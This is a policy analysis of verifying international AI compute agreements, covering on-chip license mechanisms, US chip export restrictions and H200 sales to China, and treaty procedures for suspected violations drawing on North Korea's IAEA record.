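If production in 2026 matches Epoch AI's forecast, the sample would be about 7,400 chips from Nvidia and Huawei. If laboratories could examine only a tenth of the sample in detail, the chance of examining at least one of 7,900 altered chips would fall to about 55%. A microscope might also miss chemical sabotage of the silicon. Aarne and Petrie would therefore add cameras and foreign observers at the factories, and assign finished devices to customers at random so that a cheater couldn't direct an altered batch to its own data center.

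Shared keys determine who can stop a chip. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold one key for signing operating licenses.

| Signatures a license needs | Who can keep the chip running | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Any one of them | Only all three together |
| Two of the three | Any two | Any two |
| All three | Only all three together | Any one of them |

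A state worried about foreign control would want the first arrangement, because its own signature would always be enough. But the state could then also license its own forbidden training run. A state more worried about its rivals would want all three signatures, but would then depend on those rivals for its own computing.

As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all the major powers to sign any new version of the rules, but letting a majority extend the current version if the powers disagree. This would prevent any single government from letting everyone's chips expire. The majority could still agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers, so chips would have to report which version they were running.

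The same duty would also have to apply to everyone. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, so it would give China no information about American data centers. Aarne and Petrie describe a "comprehensive" agreement in which all new data center AI chips carry the mechanism, whoever makes or buys them. The same limit on training would set back a state that is ahead more than one that is behind, but each side would have the same reason to make sure nobody could abuse the mechanism.

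### The remaining objections

The mechanism would arrive late, possibly after governments have lost some of their power to require it. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take about 4 years to spread widely enough. If work started in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The same paper estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments require such features, could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one.

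Owners would keep buying ordinary chips in the meantime. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 to about 200 million by mid-2028, the earliest date in that estimate for finished designs. Those chips would lack the mechanism, and there would be enough of them for 2,000 clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

Aarne and Petrie would register these older chips and recall some of them for modification. Petrie and colleagues also suggest an interim version in which a special network card checks a whole server protected by locks, seals and cameras. This version could be ready much sooner but would need more inspections because the server would be easier to open. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external devices could verify every kind of chip that lacks built-in security.

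A state with its own chip industry can leave the agreement by making chips without the mechanism. China could order Huawei to do this, and Huawei's yearly output is already enough for a large training run. Observers in factories might give other states some warning. Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility of spreading the supply chain so that no state can make advanced chips alone, but China is spending heavily to be able to do so.

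A state that has the hardware can try to break it open. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that even a capable state couldn't economically modify thousands of chips one at a time. It considers a back door added during design or manufacturing a greater danger, because it could affect a whole production run. The paper's standard is that tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear safeguards. That standard is reasonable for preventing large training runs, but it offers little protection for a secret that a state can steal by breaking into one device.

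Some designs are also difficult to repair because they fix the public keys or the method of checking signatures permanently in the silicon. If somebody steals the matching secret key or breaks the method, the owner has to replace the chip.

Governments could also abuse the mechanism against their own citizens or weaker states. Verify-only designs reduce this danger because the owner knows what each report contains and can refuse an unlawful request. But this does little to protect an owner whose government punishes refusals.

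For enforced agreements, Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent baseline that allows small clusters and certain approved models to run, whatever happens to the owner's license. This would stop a government from using licenses to shut down all of an owner's computing. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction to the baseline, so a loophole in its first version might last as long as the chips did.

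## Restricting a rival's chips while seeking its consent to inspection

Any hardware check on Chinese chips needs China's consent, but the United States has spent years trying to limit how many advanced chips China can get. A policy of denial limits a rival's access to chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing, on the assumption that the rival should be held back. Mutual verification requires the same rival to open its data centers and reveal how many chips it has. A government may want both, but pursuing either makes the other harder to achieve.

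### The case for denial

Restricting a rival's chips doesn't require its consent and works now, while most ways of checking its training need years of research. China has 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72%. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American level. Governments could use that time to build the tools needed for verification.

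A lead may also help with defense. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American AI companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Denying a rival chips could even make later inspections easier, because a smaller stock gives it less capacity for a secret training run. If training runs were capped at the size of Grok 4's, halving China's stock of 2 million H100-equivalents would cut the share of chip-hours it must account for from about 98% to 96%.

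Restrictions also give the US something to trade for inspections, because it would have less to offer if it already sold its best chips to everyone.

### The case against denial

A country that can't rely on foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, which foreign suppliers can neither count nor withhold. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the related argument that conceding the Chinese market would harm the United States (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)), though Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake.

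Denying a rival chips also gives it reasons to hide the ones it has, especially those it smuggled in. Even honest inspections could look like espionage, because an inspector who counts Huawei's processors and notes which parts they use would collect information that Washington could use to design its next restrictions. China already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, which makes this worry harder to dismiss.

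Limits on renting chips have a similar drawback. When a Chinese company rents chips from an American cloud company, a business subject to US law has records of its name, payments and hours of use. If the Chinese company moves its work to a data center in China, the US loses access to such records.

The US could instead restrict chips first, then relax the restrictions in exchange for inspections. For this to work, China must still want the chips when the offer comes and believe that the US will keep its word. Inspectors also need usable tools before China can do without foreign chips, although they could begin a simple inventory with existing tools.

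### Nvidia's H200 and the missing demand

Sales of Nvidia's H200 tested whether China still wanted American chips. President Trump said after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the US began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News explained that the chips traveled through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The arrangement therefore raised money as well as serving strategic aims.

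China was slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese buyers had American licenses but deliveries were still negligible. That month, analysts said Beijing would allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while pursuing self-sufficiency (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

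In August, Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne reported that Chinese technology companies also wanted the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, but that Beijing was reluctant to depend more on American technology.

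Nvidia then stopped shipping AI chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25, but left such sales out of its next forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, didn't explain why. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

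At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, less than a sixth of the number in Hong Kong. Whoever compiled an inventory would have to explain where the rest came from. The two governments might also disagree about whether the chips in Hong Kong are in China. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing still requires import approval before the chips can enter the mainland.

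The stockpile has roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026. Beijing has left all of it in storage even though Chinese companies want it. Years of being denied chips may have convinced Chinese leaders that American supply can end suddenly, as it did in November. But China was subsidizing chipmaking long before the US controls of 2022, so it might have restricted imports anyway. The H200 episode isn't enough to tell which explanation matters more, but it shows that relaxing a control doesn't necessarily restore demand, and that permission to buy H200s may now be worth little in a negotiation.

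The reported training bottleneck suggests that denying China chips has slowed its developers. But Beijing's own import limits cause part of the shortage, and nobody can tell from the stockpile how much better Chinese models would be with more chips. Huawei's output remains tiny compared with Nvidia's. The goal of self-sufficiency therefore already shapes Chinese policy, though Chinese factories are far from achieving it.

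### The November rule on renting chips

The US rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

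Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule applies its licensing threshold of about 760 H100s. The rule looks at where the customer's ultimate parent company is located, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. It also counts linked data centers together. Otherwise, decentralized training could stay under the threshold by spreading a run over many smaller rentals.

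The rule also applies when a data center's use changes after the original sale. Operators that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The government is taking public comments until January 19.

The rule and China's import limits together put Chinese developers in a difficult position. China requires most of their H200 allowance to stay outside the mainland, but a foreign data center that offered one of them 100,000 H200s would be at about 130 times the American threshold. The rule doesn't forbid such a project outright, so its effect will depend on how many licenses the US grants.

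The rule also affects countries that aren't its main target. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials worry that the chips will be diverted to China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption favors the American cloud companies that already own most of the world's compute, and some governments may respond by looking for other suppliers.

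American controls have become looser in another respect. The November rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries and controlled some model weights. The United States now aims its restrictions more narrowly at China and the routes Chinese companies might use to get chips.

### What the two summits produced

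The Trump administration calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. Its agreements with China about SI therefore concern AI in general, not only future systems that surpass human abilities.

Before the Washington summit in September, Trump said he expected no guardrails and wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". He described this as China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

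The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for super intelligence incidents. The next meeting of the dialogue is due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments confirmed the channel, although China's one-page statement gave few details. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

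The two leaders talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

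| Reported outcome | Who announced it | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue (Washington) | Both governments | What the meetings should decide |
| Incident channel (Washington) | Both governments | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Minimum guardrails (Shenzhen) | Trump | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent | How either side could check |

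None of these outcomes commits either government to declare its chips, admit inspectors or give notice of a training run. The incident channel comes closest to verification, since it might eventually carry such notices, but the other side couldn't use it to check whether they were true.

Trump also told the Shenzhen gathering that the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that he acknowledged harmful elements in AI that need careful management. His objection to global rules doesn't strictly exclude bilateral inspections. But an agreement that limited training would restrict American companies, and he has given little sign of accepting that.

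### What China has and hasn't offered

Chinese leaders speak more favorably about international AI rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In its account of the September talks, China proposed continuing the AI dialogue and jointly preventing misuse and abuse (Stan, 2026, in *‘Always under human control’*). In Shenzhen, Xi again asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. But according to EconoTimes, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

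Some Chinese scholars are optimistic. A Fudan University commentary (2026) on the leaders' May meeting in Beijing called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the meeting had brought AI into a more practical framework for strategic talks. Another Fudan commentary argues that both countries have begun to see the need to govern the risks of frontier models, and that this shared technical understanding gives them a foundation for working together. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more cautious about the meeting and considered the promise of its new channels uncertain.

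None of these Chinese statements offers access to a data center, and a government can sincerely want shared safety standards and still refuse foreign inspectors. But the statements do suggest that Beijing might more easily accept inspections if they were presented as joint protection against AI accidents and misuse, separate from American export enforcement. It would be hard to keep the two separate while the American government ran both.

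China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the July conference, Asia Times reported. It can therefore try to shape international practice without first reaching an agreement with Washington.

### When would each side open its sites?

A simple game with invented numbers can show how chip denial affects the decision to accept inspection. Suppose each country gains 1 from seeing inside the other's sites and loses 2 from exposing its own. If both open their sites, they can also make an agreement worth 3 to each, so each gets 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

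If the model also includes US restrictions on China's chips, the US gains 1 from a larger lead and China loses 1 from having fewer chips. China loses another 2 if it opens its sites to inspectors while the restrictions stay in force, because the US can use what the inspectors learn to tighten them. The table lists the American payoff first.

| Who opens its sites | No denial | Denial continues regardless | US ends denial if China opens |
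|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| United States only | −2, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| China only | 1, −2 | 2, −5 | 1, −2 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Without chip denial, each country does best by matching the other. If the US opens its sites to inspection, China gets 2 by opening and 1 by staying closed. If the US stays closed, China gets −2 by opening and 0 by staying closed. China will therefore open only if it thinks the US is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

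If the US keeps restricting China's chips whether or not China accepts inspection, China is always better off refusing inspection, and the US then does better by refusing it too. China refuses because the restrictions make exposure through inspection more dangerous, not because of the chip shortage itself, which harms China equally whether or not it accepts.

The result changes if the US would end its restrictions once China opened its sites. China would then need only a one-third chance that the US would open its own, though the US would still need to be two-thirds confident about China. This is the best argument for restricting first and trading the restrictions away later, because an offer to lift them can make inspection more attractive than if there had never been any.

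China would also have to believe the offer. Even if it were certain that the US would open its sites, it would keep its own sites closed if it thought there was less than a one-third chance that the restrictions would end. The recent record gives Beijing little reason for confidence. The US allowed H200 sales in January, shipments had stopped by November, and a new restriction took effect during a summit. Congress may also use the annual defense bill to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would limit what any president could promise.

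Supporters and opponents of denial could accept this table but disagree about the numbers. If the lead is worth 1 to the US, an agreement with open sites is better for the US than denial with closed sites. If the lead is worth 3, denial is better. If China's chip industry grows, denial would benefit the US less and harm China less, so the US would have less to gain from waiting and less to offer later.

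### Four possible bargains

| Bargain | What the US gives | What China gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for inspection | Licenses to buy or rent chips | Access to its sites | China may not want the chips on offer |
| Freeze on new controls | No new restrictions for a fixed time | A list of its large sites | Existing restrictions remain |
| Reciprocal pilot visits | Access to one site | Access to one site | One chosen site says little about the rest |
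| Transparency first, limits later | An inventory and notices of large runs | The same | Limits may never follow |

Trading chips for inspections could be a good deal for the US even if it had to supply a large cluster. Selling China 100,000 more H200s would raise its expected stock of 1.73 million H100e by about 6%, but that estimate could be too low by as much as 950,000 H100e. If inspections removed much of this uncertainty, the US might learn about far more compute than it had supplied, but they would have to cover all of China's sites, not just the new cluster.

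The idle chips in Hong Kong are the main difficulty. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under license, so the US is offering hardware that Beijing already hesitates to accept. Licenses for remote access might be more attractive, especially to Chinese developers that rent chips abroad. These licenses would also suit the US better, because a cloud company can end a rental. The November rule already requires licenses, so officials could grant some in return for inspections in China.

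A freeze is less generous but simpler. The two governments have already shown that they can agree on short pauses. In September they extended their trade truce by two months, to January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China could offer its own pause on rare earth export restrictions, which it imposed in response to American tariffs and which cut the supply to the US and other countries. An agreement would have to let the US keep enforcing its existing rules, or smugglers would benefit. It would also have to specify whether a stricter reading of an existing rule counts as a new rule.

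The United States and China could run reciprocal pilot visits without new technology or relaxation of controls. A small team could check a sample of chips at one commercial data center in each country in about two days. Each host would presumably choose a site with few secrets and no missing chips, so a clean result would be weak evidence of honesty. The visits would still test the chip readers, the rules on what inspectors may see and the procedure for resolving a discrepancy. The American government would first have to find a company willing to admit Chinese inspectors, or require one to do so.

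George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two countries might build trust by starting with something relatively easy. He was talking about farm trade, but the reasoning also applies to pilot visits. In the game above, a visit to a single site would reduce the harm from exposure for both sides but provide much less of the benefit.

A transparency-first approach would go further. The governments would exchange chip inventories and notices of large training runs, possibly through the SI Dialogue, and discuss limits after a few years, when they could base them on counted chips instead of estimates. China would give up more secrecy than America in this exchange, because researchers can already trace much of America's compute from public information, while China's is harder to see. China could reasonably ask for a freeze on new controls while the exchange lasted.

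The most realistic combination is probably two pilot visits during a short freeze, followed by remote-access licenses if both go well. Each government could stop after any step without losing much. Waiting for a complete verification system before offering anything would be riskier, because the verification hardware might not be ready until the 2030s, and American chips could be worth less to China by then.

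### Is policy moving toward transparency?

The United States is adding talks with China to its policy of restricting China's access to chips. The Treasury helped write the rule on remote access, and its secretary, Bessent, also focused on setting up the incident channel before the Washington summit. After Shenzhen, he said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition between the two countries and that remote access had been "curtailed".

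American officials are learning more about the chips that American companies sell through location checks, customer lists and export reports, but these measures don't give China a comparable view of American data centers. China is limiting its purchases of American chips while calling for cooperation on safety. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected competition to continue alongside a shared interest in reducing risk.

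The talks still have some value. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. Governments whose officials meet regularly could arrange a pilot visit much faster than governments with no channel.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce expires on January 10, and foreign data centers need licenses for their existing Chinese customers by February 17. Those dates give the two governments an opportunity to exchange some remote access to chips for a first inspection visit, but they did not mention such a deal in their announcements in Washington or Shenzhen.

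## Responding to a suspected violation

An agreement that lets inspectors into a rival's data centers also has to specify what happens when they find something suspicious. Missing chips or an odd power reading could come from a clerical error, a broken meter or a secret training run, and at first the inspectors can't tell which.

### From discrepancy to finding

Nuclear safeguards and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same five steps for responding to a suspected violation, but different people make the decisions.

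| Step | Nuclear safeguards | MIRI's draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Inspectors report it to the IAEA's director general | Any member can raise a concern |
| Explanation | The director general asks the state | The state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days |
| Special inspection | The director general requests it, and the Board of Governors, a group of member states, can declare it urgent | The Executive Council approves it by consensus, and the state must give access within 24 hours |
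| Finding | Board of Governors | Executive Council |
| Response | The Board reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | The Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force |

If the Council approved an inspection the day after the explanation was due, inspectors could enter the site about a week after the complaint. In the 24 hours before they entered, officials from another member could watch the site and search anyone leaving it.

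The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the Council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

A state can still refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself, so the verifier wouldn't have to prove what was happening at the site. When the IAEA's Board finds a violation, it must call on the state to remedy it. An AI agreement should require the same step, because a company may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge.

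### Closing a false alarm

The procedure should start with the checks that reveal least, such as reviewing job records and recounting the chips. Repeating part of the work in a shared facility should come last. If the results match, other members need to know only that the verifier has closed the case. If the evidence is secret, the deciding body can meet in private, as the IAEA's Board did over North Korea.

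Dismissing an alarm too easily is also a risk. In September 1992 IAEA officials visited two suspect sites in North Korea. They became convinced that one was unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. At the other they saw what looked like a one-storey building holding military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction later showed a lower storey hidden by landscaping. A guided tour may not be enough to settle a question, so the two sides should agree in advance which measurements would settle it.

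### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel just once, in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997).

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. Samples from the same operation should have matched, but these didn't, and the analysis pointed to several operations. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere, though the samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

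The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives most of the dates that followed, and Fischer gives the last two.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | Inconsistencies begin to emerge |
| February 9, 1993 | Blix formally requests a special inspection of two suspected waste sites |
| February 25 | The Board calls access "essential and urgent" |
| March 12 | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty |
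| April 1 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council |
| May 11 | The Security Council invites North Korea to comply, with 13 votes in favor and two abstentions |
| June 11 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal a day before it would take effect |

North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had used another country's intelligence, including American satellite images. Blix replied that military use didn't exempt a site from inspection and offered to discuss how to protect its secrets. His case was stronger because the agency's own samples had already given it grounds for suspicion. China would probably make the same objection if the US supplied the evidence against one of its data centers, so a complaint should rest on the inspectors' own measurements wherever possible.

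### What detection did and didn't achieve

Within months, inspectors used small samples to show that North Korea's declaration was false. But the IAEA's Board found only that North Korea was refusing required access and that the agency couldn't rule out that nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. The Board didn't establish how much plutonium was missing.

In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded its reactor, destroying the evidence of the fuel's history. The US proposed sanctions in June, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter led to talks and, in October, to the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its known plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which would cost about $4 billion. It also stopped building reactors, one of which could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, although critics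 objected that it was being paid to stop doing something it should never have done.

Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency never managed to verify the original declaration. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Detection had helped bring about a deal that limited further production for eight years, but it didn't recover what North Korea had already made.

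An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with weights from a finished training run. It should at least require a state to preserve its logs and snapshots from the moment it receives a complaint, and treat destroying them as a violation. It also needs a stricter exit clause than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. 100,000 H100s could finish three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Inspections and limits would have to stay in force throughout the notice period, and ideally for longer.

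### Breakout time

Breakout time is the interval between a party's decision to cheat and the completion of a forbidden training run. To stop the run, the other parties need:

detection time + response time < breakout time

A state may need two years to build a new data center, but it can start misusing a working, declared site almost immediately, so its breakout time there is little more than the training time. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s. The timeline below uses the draft treaty's deadlines and assumes that a power meter raises an alarm after one day, the Council approves an inspection in one day, and reaching a finding takes three days.

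| Event | Day | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and complaint | 1 | 3% |
| Explanation due | 6 | 21% |
| Council approves inspection | 7 | 24% |
| Inspectors enter | 8 | 28% |
| Inspection ends | 10 | 34% |
| Council makes a finding | 13 | 45% |

That leaves 16 days for a response. The steps after the alarm take 12 days, so the alarm has to come by day 17 for the finding to arrive before the run ends. In 1993 the IAEA took 51 days to get from its formal request to a finding, which would be far too long here. A site as large as New Carlisle would finish the run in four days, before the explanation was due.

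How quickly a site can break a compute limit depends as much on the limit as on the size of the site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, too quickly for the treaty to rely on complaints. The draft would instead keep inspectors at the data centers and have chips switched off if the inspectors couldn't verify them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. For this site, that means stretching a 29-day run to about eight years, or leaving the violator with no more than 1,000 usable H100s.

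Confirming a violation doesn't stop the violator's chips from running. If the violator owns the site, other states can't shut it down without using force. They can only keep the violator from benefiting, for example by resuming their own training. They have until the violator gains a decisive advantage to do this, and gaining one may take longer than a single training run.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this longer window for two countries that pause AI development. In the main example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause. Because both countries keep adding chips, it would need only 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two, even though neither country's AI has improved. If the two countries had equal compute from the start, catching up would take 4.4 months instead of 12 for cheating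 that began at the start of the pause. A response procedure that was fast enough when the agreement began could therefore become too slow.

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 < 2.5

This holds when p is above about 32%. The values are illustrative. At 32%, about two-thirds of attempts would still succeed, which is poor protection if one success could be catastrophic. The threat to resume racing must also be believable. When Gan assumes that a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather wait than respond to a violation during the first six months of the pause, so its threat does not deter violations.

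### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks and find that lower thresholds affect each task differently.

Monitoring declared chips has no clear point at which it stops working, because inspectors can watch each chip however small the forbidden run is, though the cost rises as the run shrinks. Tracking new chips also works well while only a few factories can make them. The search for hidden sites fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors can't rule out a hidden site with the computing power of nearly 100,000 H100 chips, which could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month without triggering the compliance procedure.

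Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort for declared sites is complete shutdown, which works when the violator is a company whose government cooperates. It is much less reliable when the violator is the government itself and it controls the building. They cover detection but leave open what response would deter a state.

### Penalties when supply is dispersed

If no country controls the supply of chips, other states can still withhold things the violator would rather not replace.

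| Penalty | When it takes effect | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending chip rentals abroad | Immediately | The violator's own clusters |
| Withholding new chips | Over months or years | Domestic production, smuggling, other sellers |
| Withholding memory and machine parts | When stocks run out | Stockpiles and local substitutes |
| Ending software support | Gradually | Existing software keeps working |
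| Closing markets | Over months | Losses to the countries that close them |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the option of revoking a chip's license to run, but this works only on chips built to require one.

Withholding new chips can quickly shrink a state's share of the world's compute. If a violator holds 10% and receives nothing new while the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, its share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. However, it keeps the chips it already has. Ten percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents delivered by the end of 2025 is 2 million, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half. The penalty therefore makes the state less competitive over time but does little to prevent another violation.

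Cutting off chip sales is less effective if the violator makes its own chips. Suppose a state holds 10 of the world's 100 units of compute, and the world total grows to 250 in a year. The state would need 15 new units to keep its 10% share. If its factories made three, its share would fall to 5.2%, and if they made 7.5, it would fall to 7%. Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100 equivalents would raise China's stock from 2 million to 2.88 million, or almost 6% of a world total of 50 million. Other suppliers could slow that output by withholding high-bandwidth memory, but only once Huawei's stockpile ran out.

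Ending compute rentals is the fastest penalty and needs the fewest governments, because American companies own most of the world's compute. Broader sanctions need wide support. The Security Council can't impose them on the United States or China, since both have a veto, so a coalition would have to agree on its penalties beforehand. It would help if the penalties took effect automatically after a finding of a violation unless members voted to suspend them.

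### Making trade depend on certification

States can use access to their markets as leverage whether or not they make chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Certified countries could refuse to export specialized hardware to uncertified ones and ban imports from them of goods made with AI anywhere in the supply chain. The organization could also make both restrictions a condition of certification. Each newly certified country would then close its market to those goods, giving the remaining countries more reason to join.

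The idea has precedents in aviation and shipping, as well as in the peer reviews against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how the international aviation and shipping bodies monitor whether jurisdictions have adopted suitable rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them.

Certification would probably work best against a small or medium-sized country that hosts a foreign company's data center and depends on exports. Suspending the United States or China would hurt nearly everybody else, so members might hesitate. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involved AI, and as more companies use AI, the ban could cover almost all trade. The proposal deals with civilian AI, so a secret military run would fall outside it unless members agreed otherwise.

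### The risk of escalation

MIRI's draft allows a member with credible evidence to act alone to stop the development of superintelligence. Its "Protective Actions" include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. These must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, come after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council reviews the action, and other members promise not to retaliate.

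The paper argues that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that written rules make the threat clearer and easier to limit. It cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-armed state might break its promise not to retaliate, especially if it believed the accusation was false.

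A suspected violation might well be a false alarm. At the rates in the earlier power-monitoring example, a government that attacked after every unexamined alarm would be wrong about two times out of three. A short breakout time makes this mistake more likely, because leaders may fear that an inspection will finish too late.

Governments can lower the risk by starting with reversible steps, such as pausing rentals and chip deliveries while inspectors work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the verification system, which would also make it harder for one government to use an alarm as a pretext. The United States and China could make the first request for an explanation through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, if they decide that a suspected training run counts as an incident.
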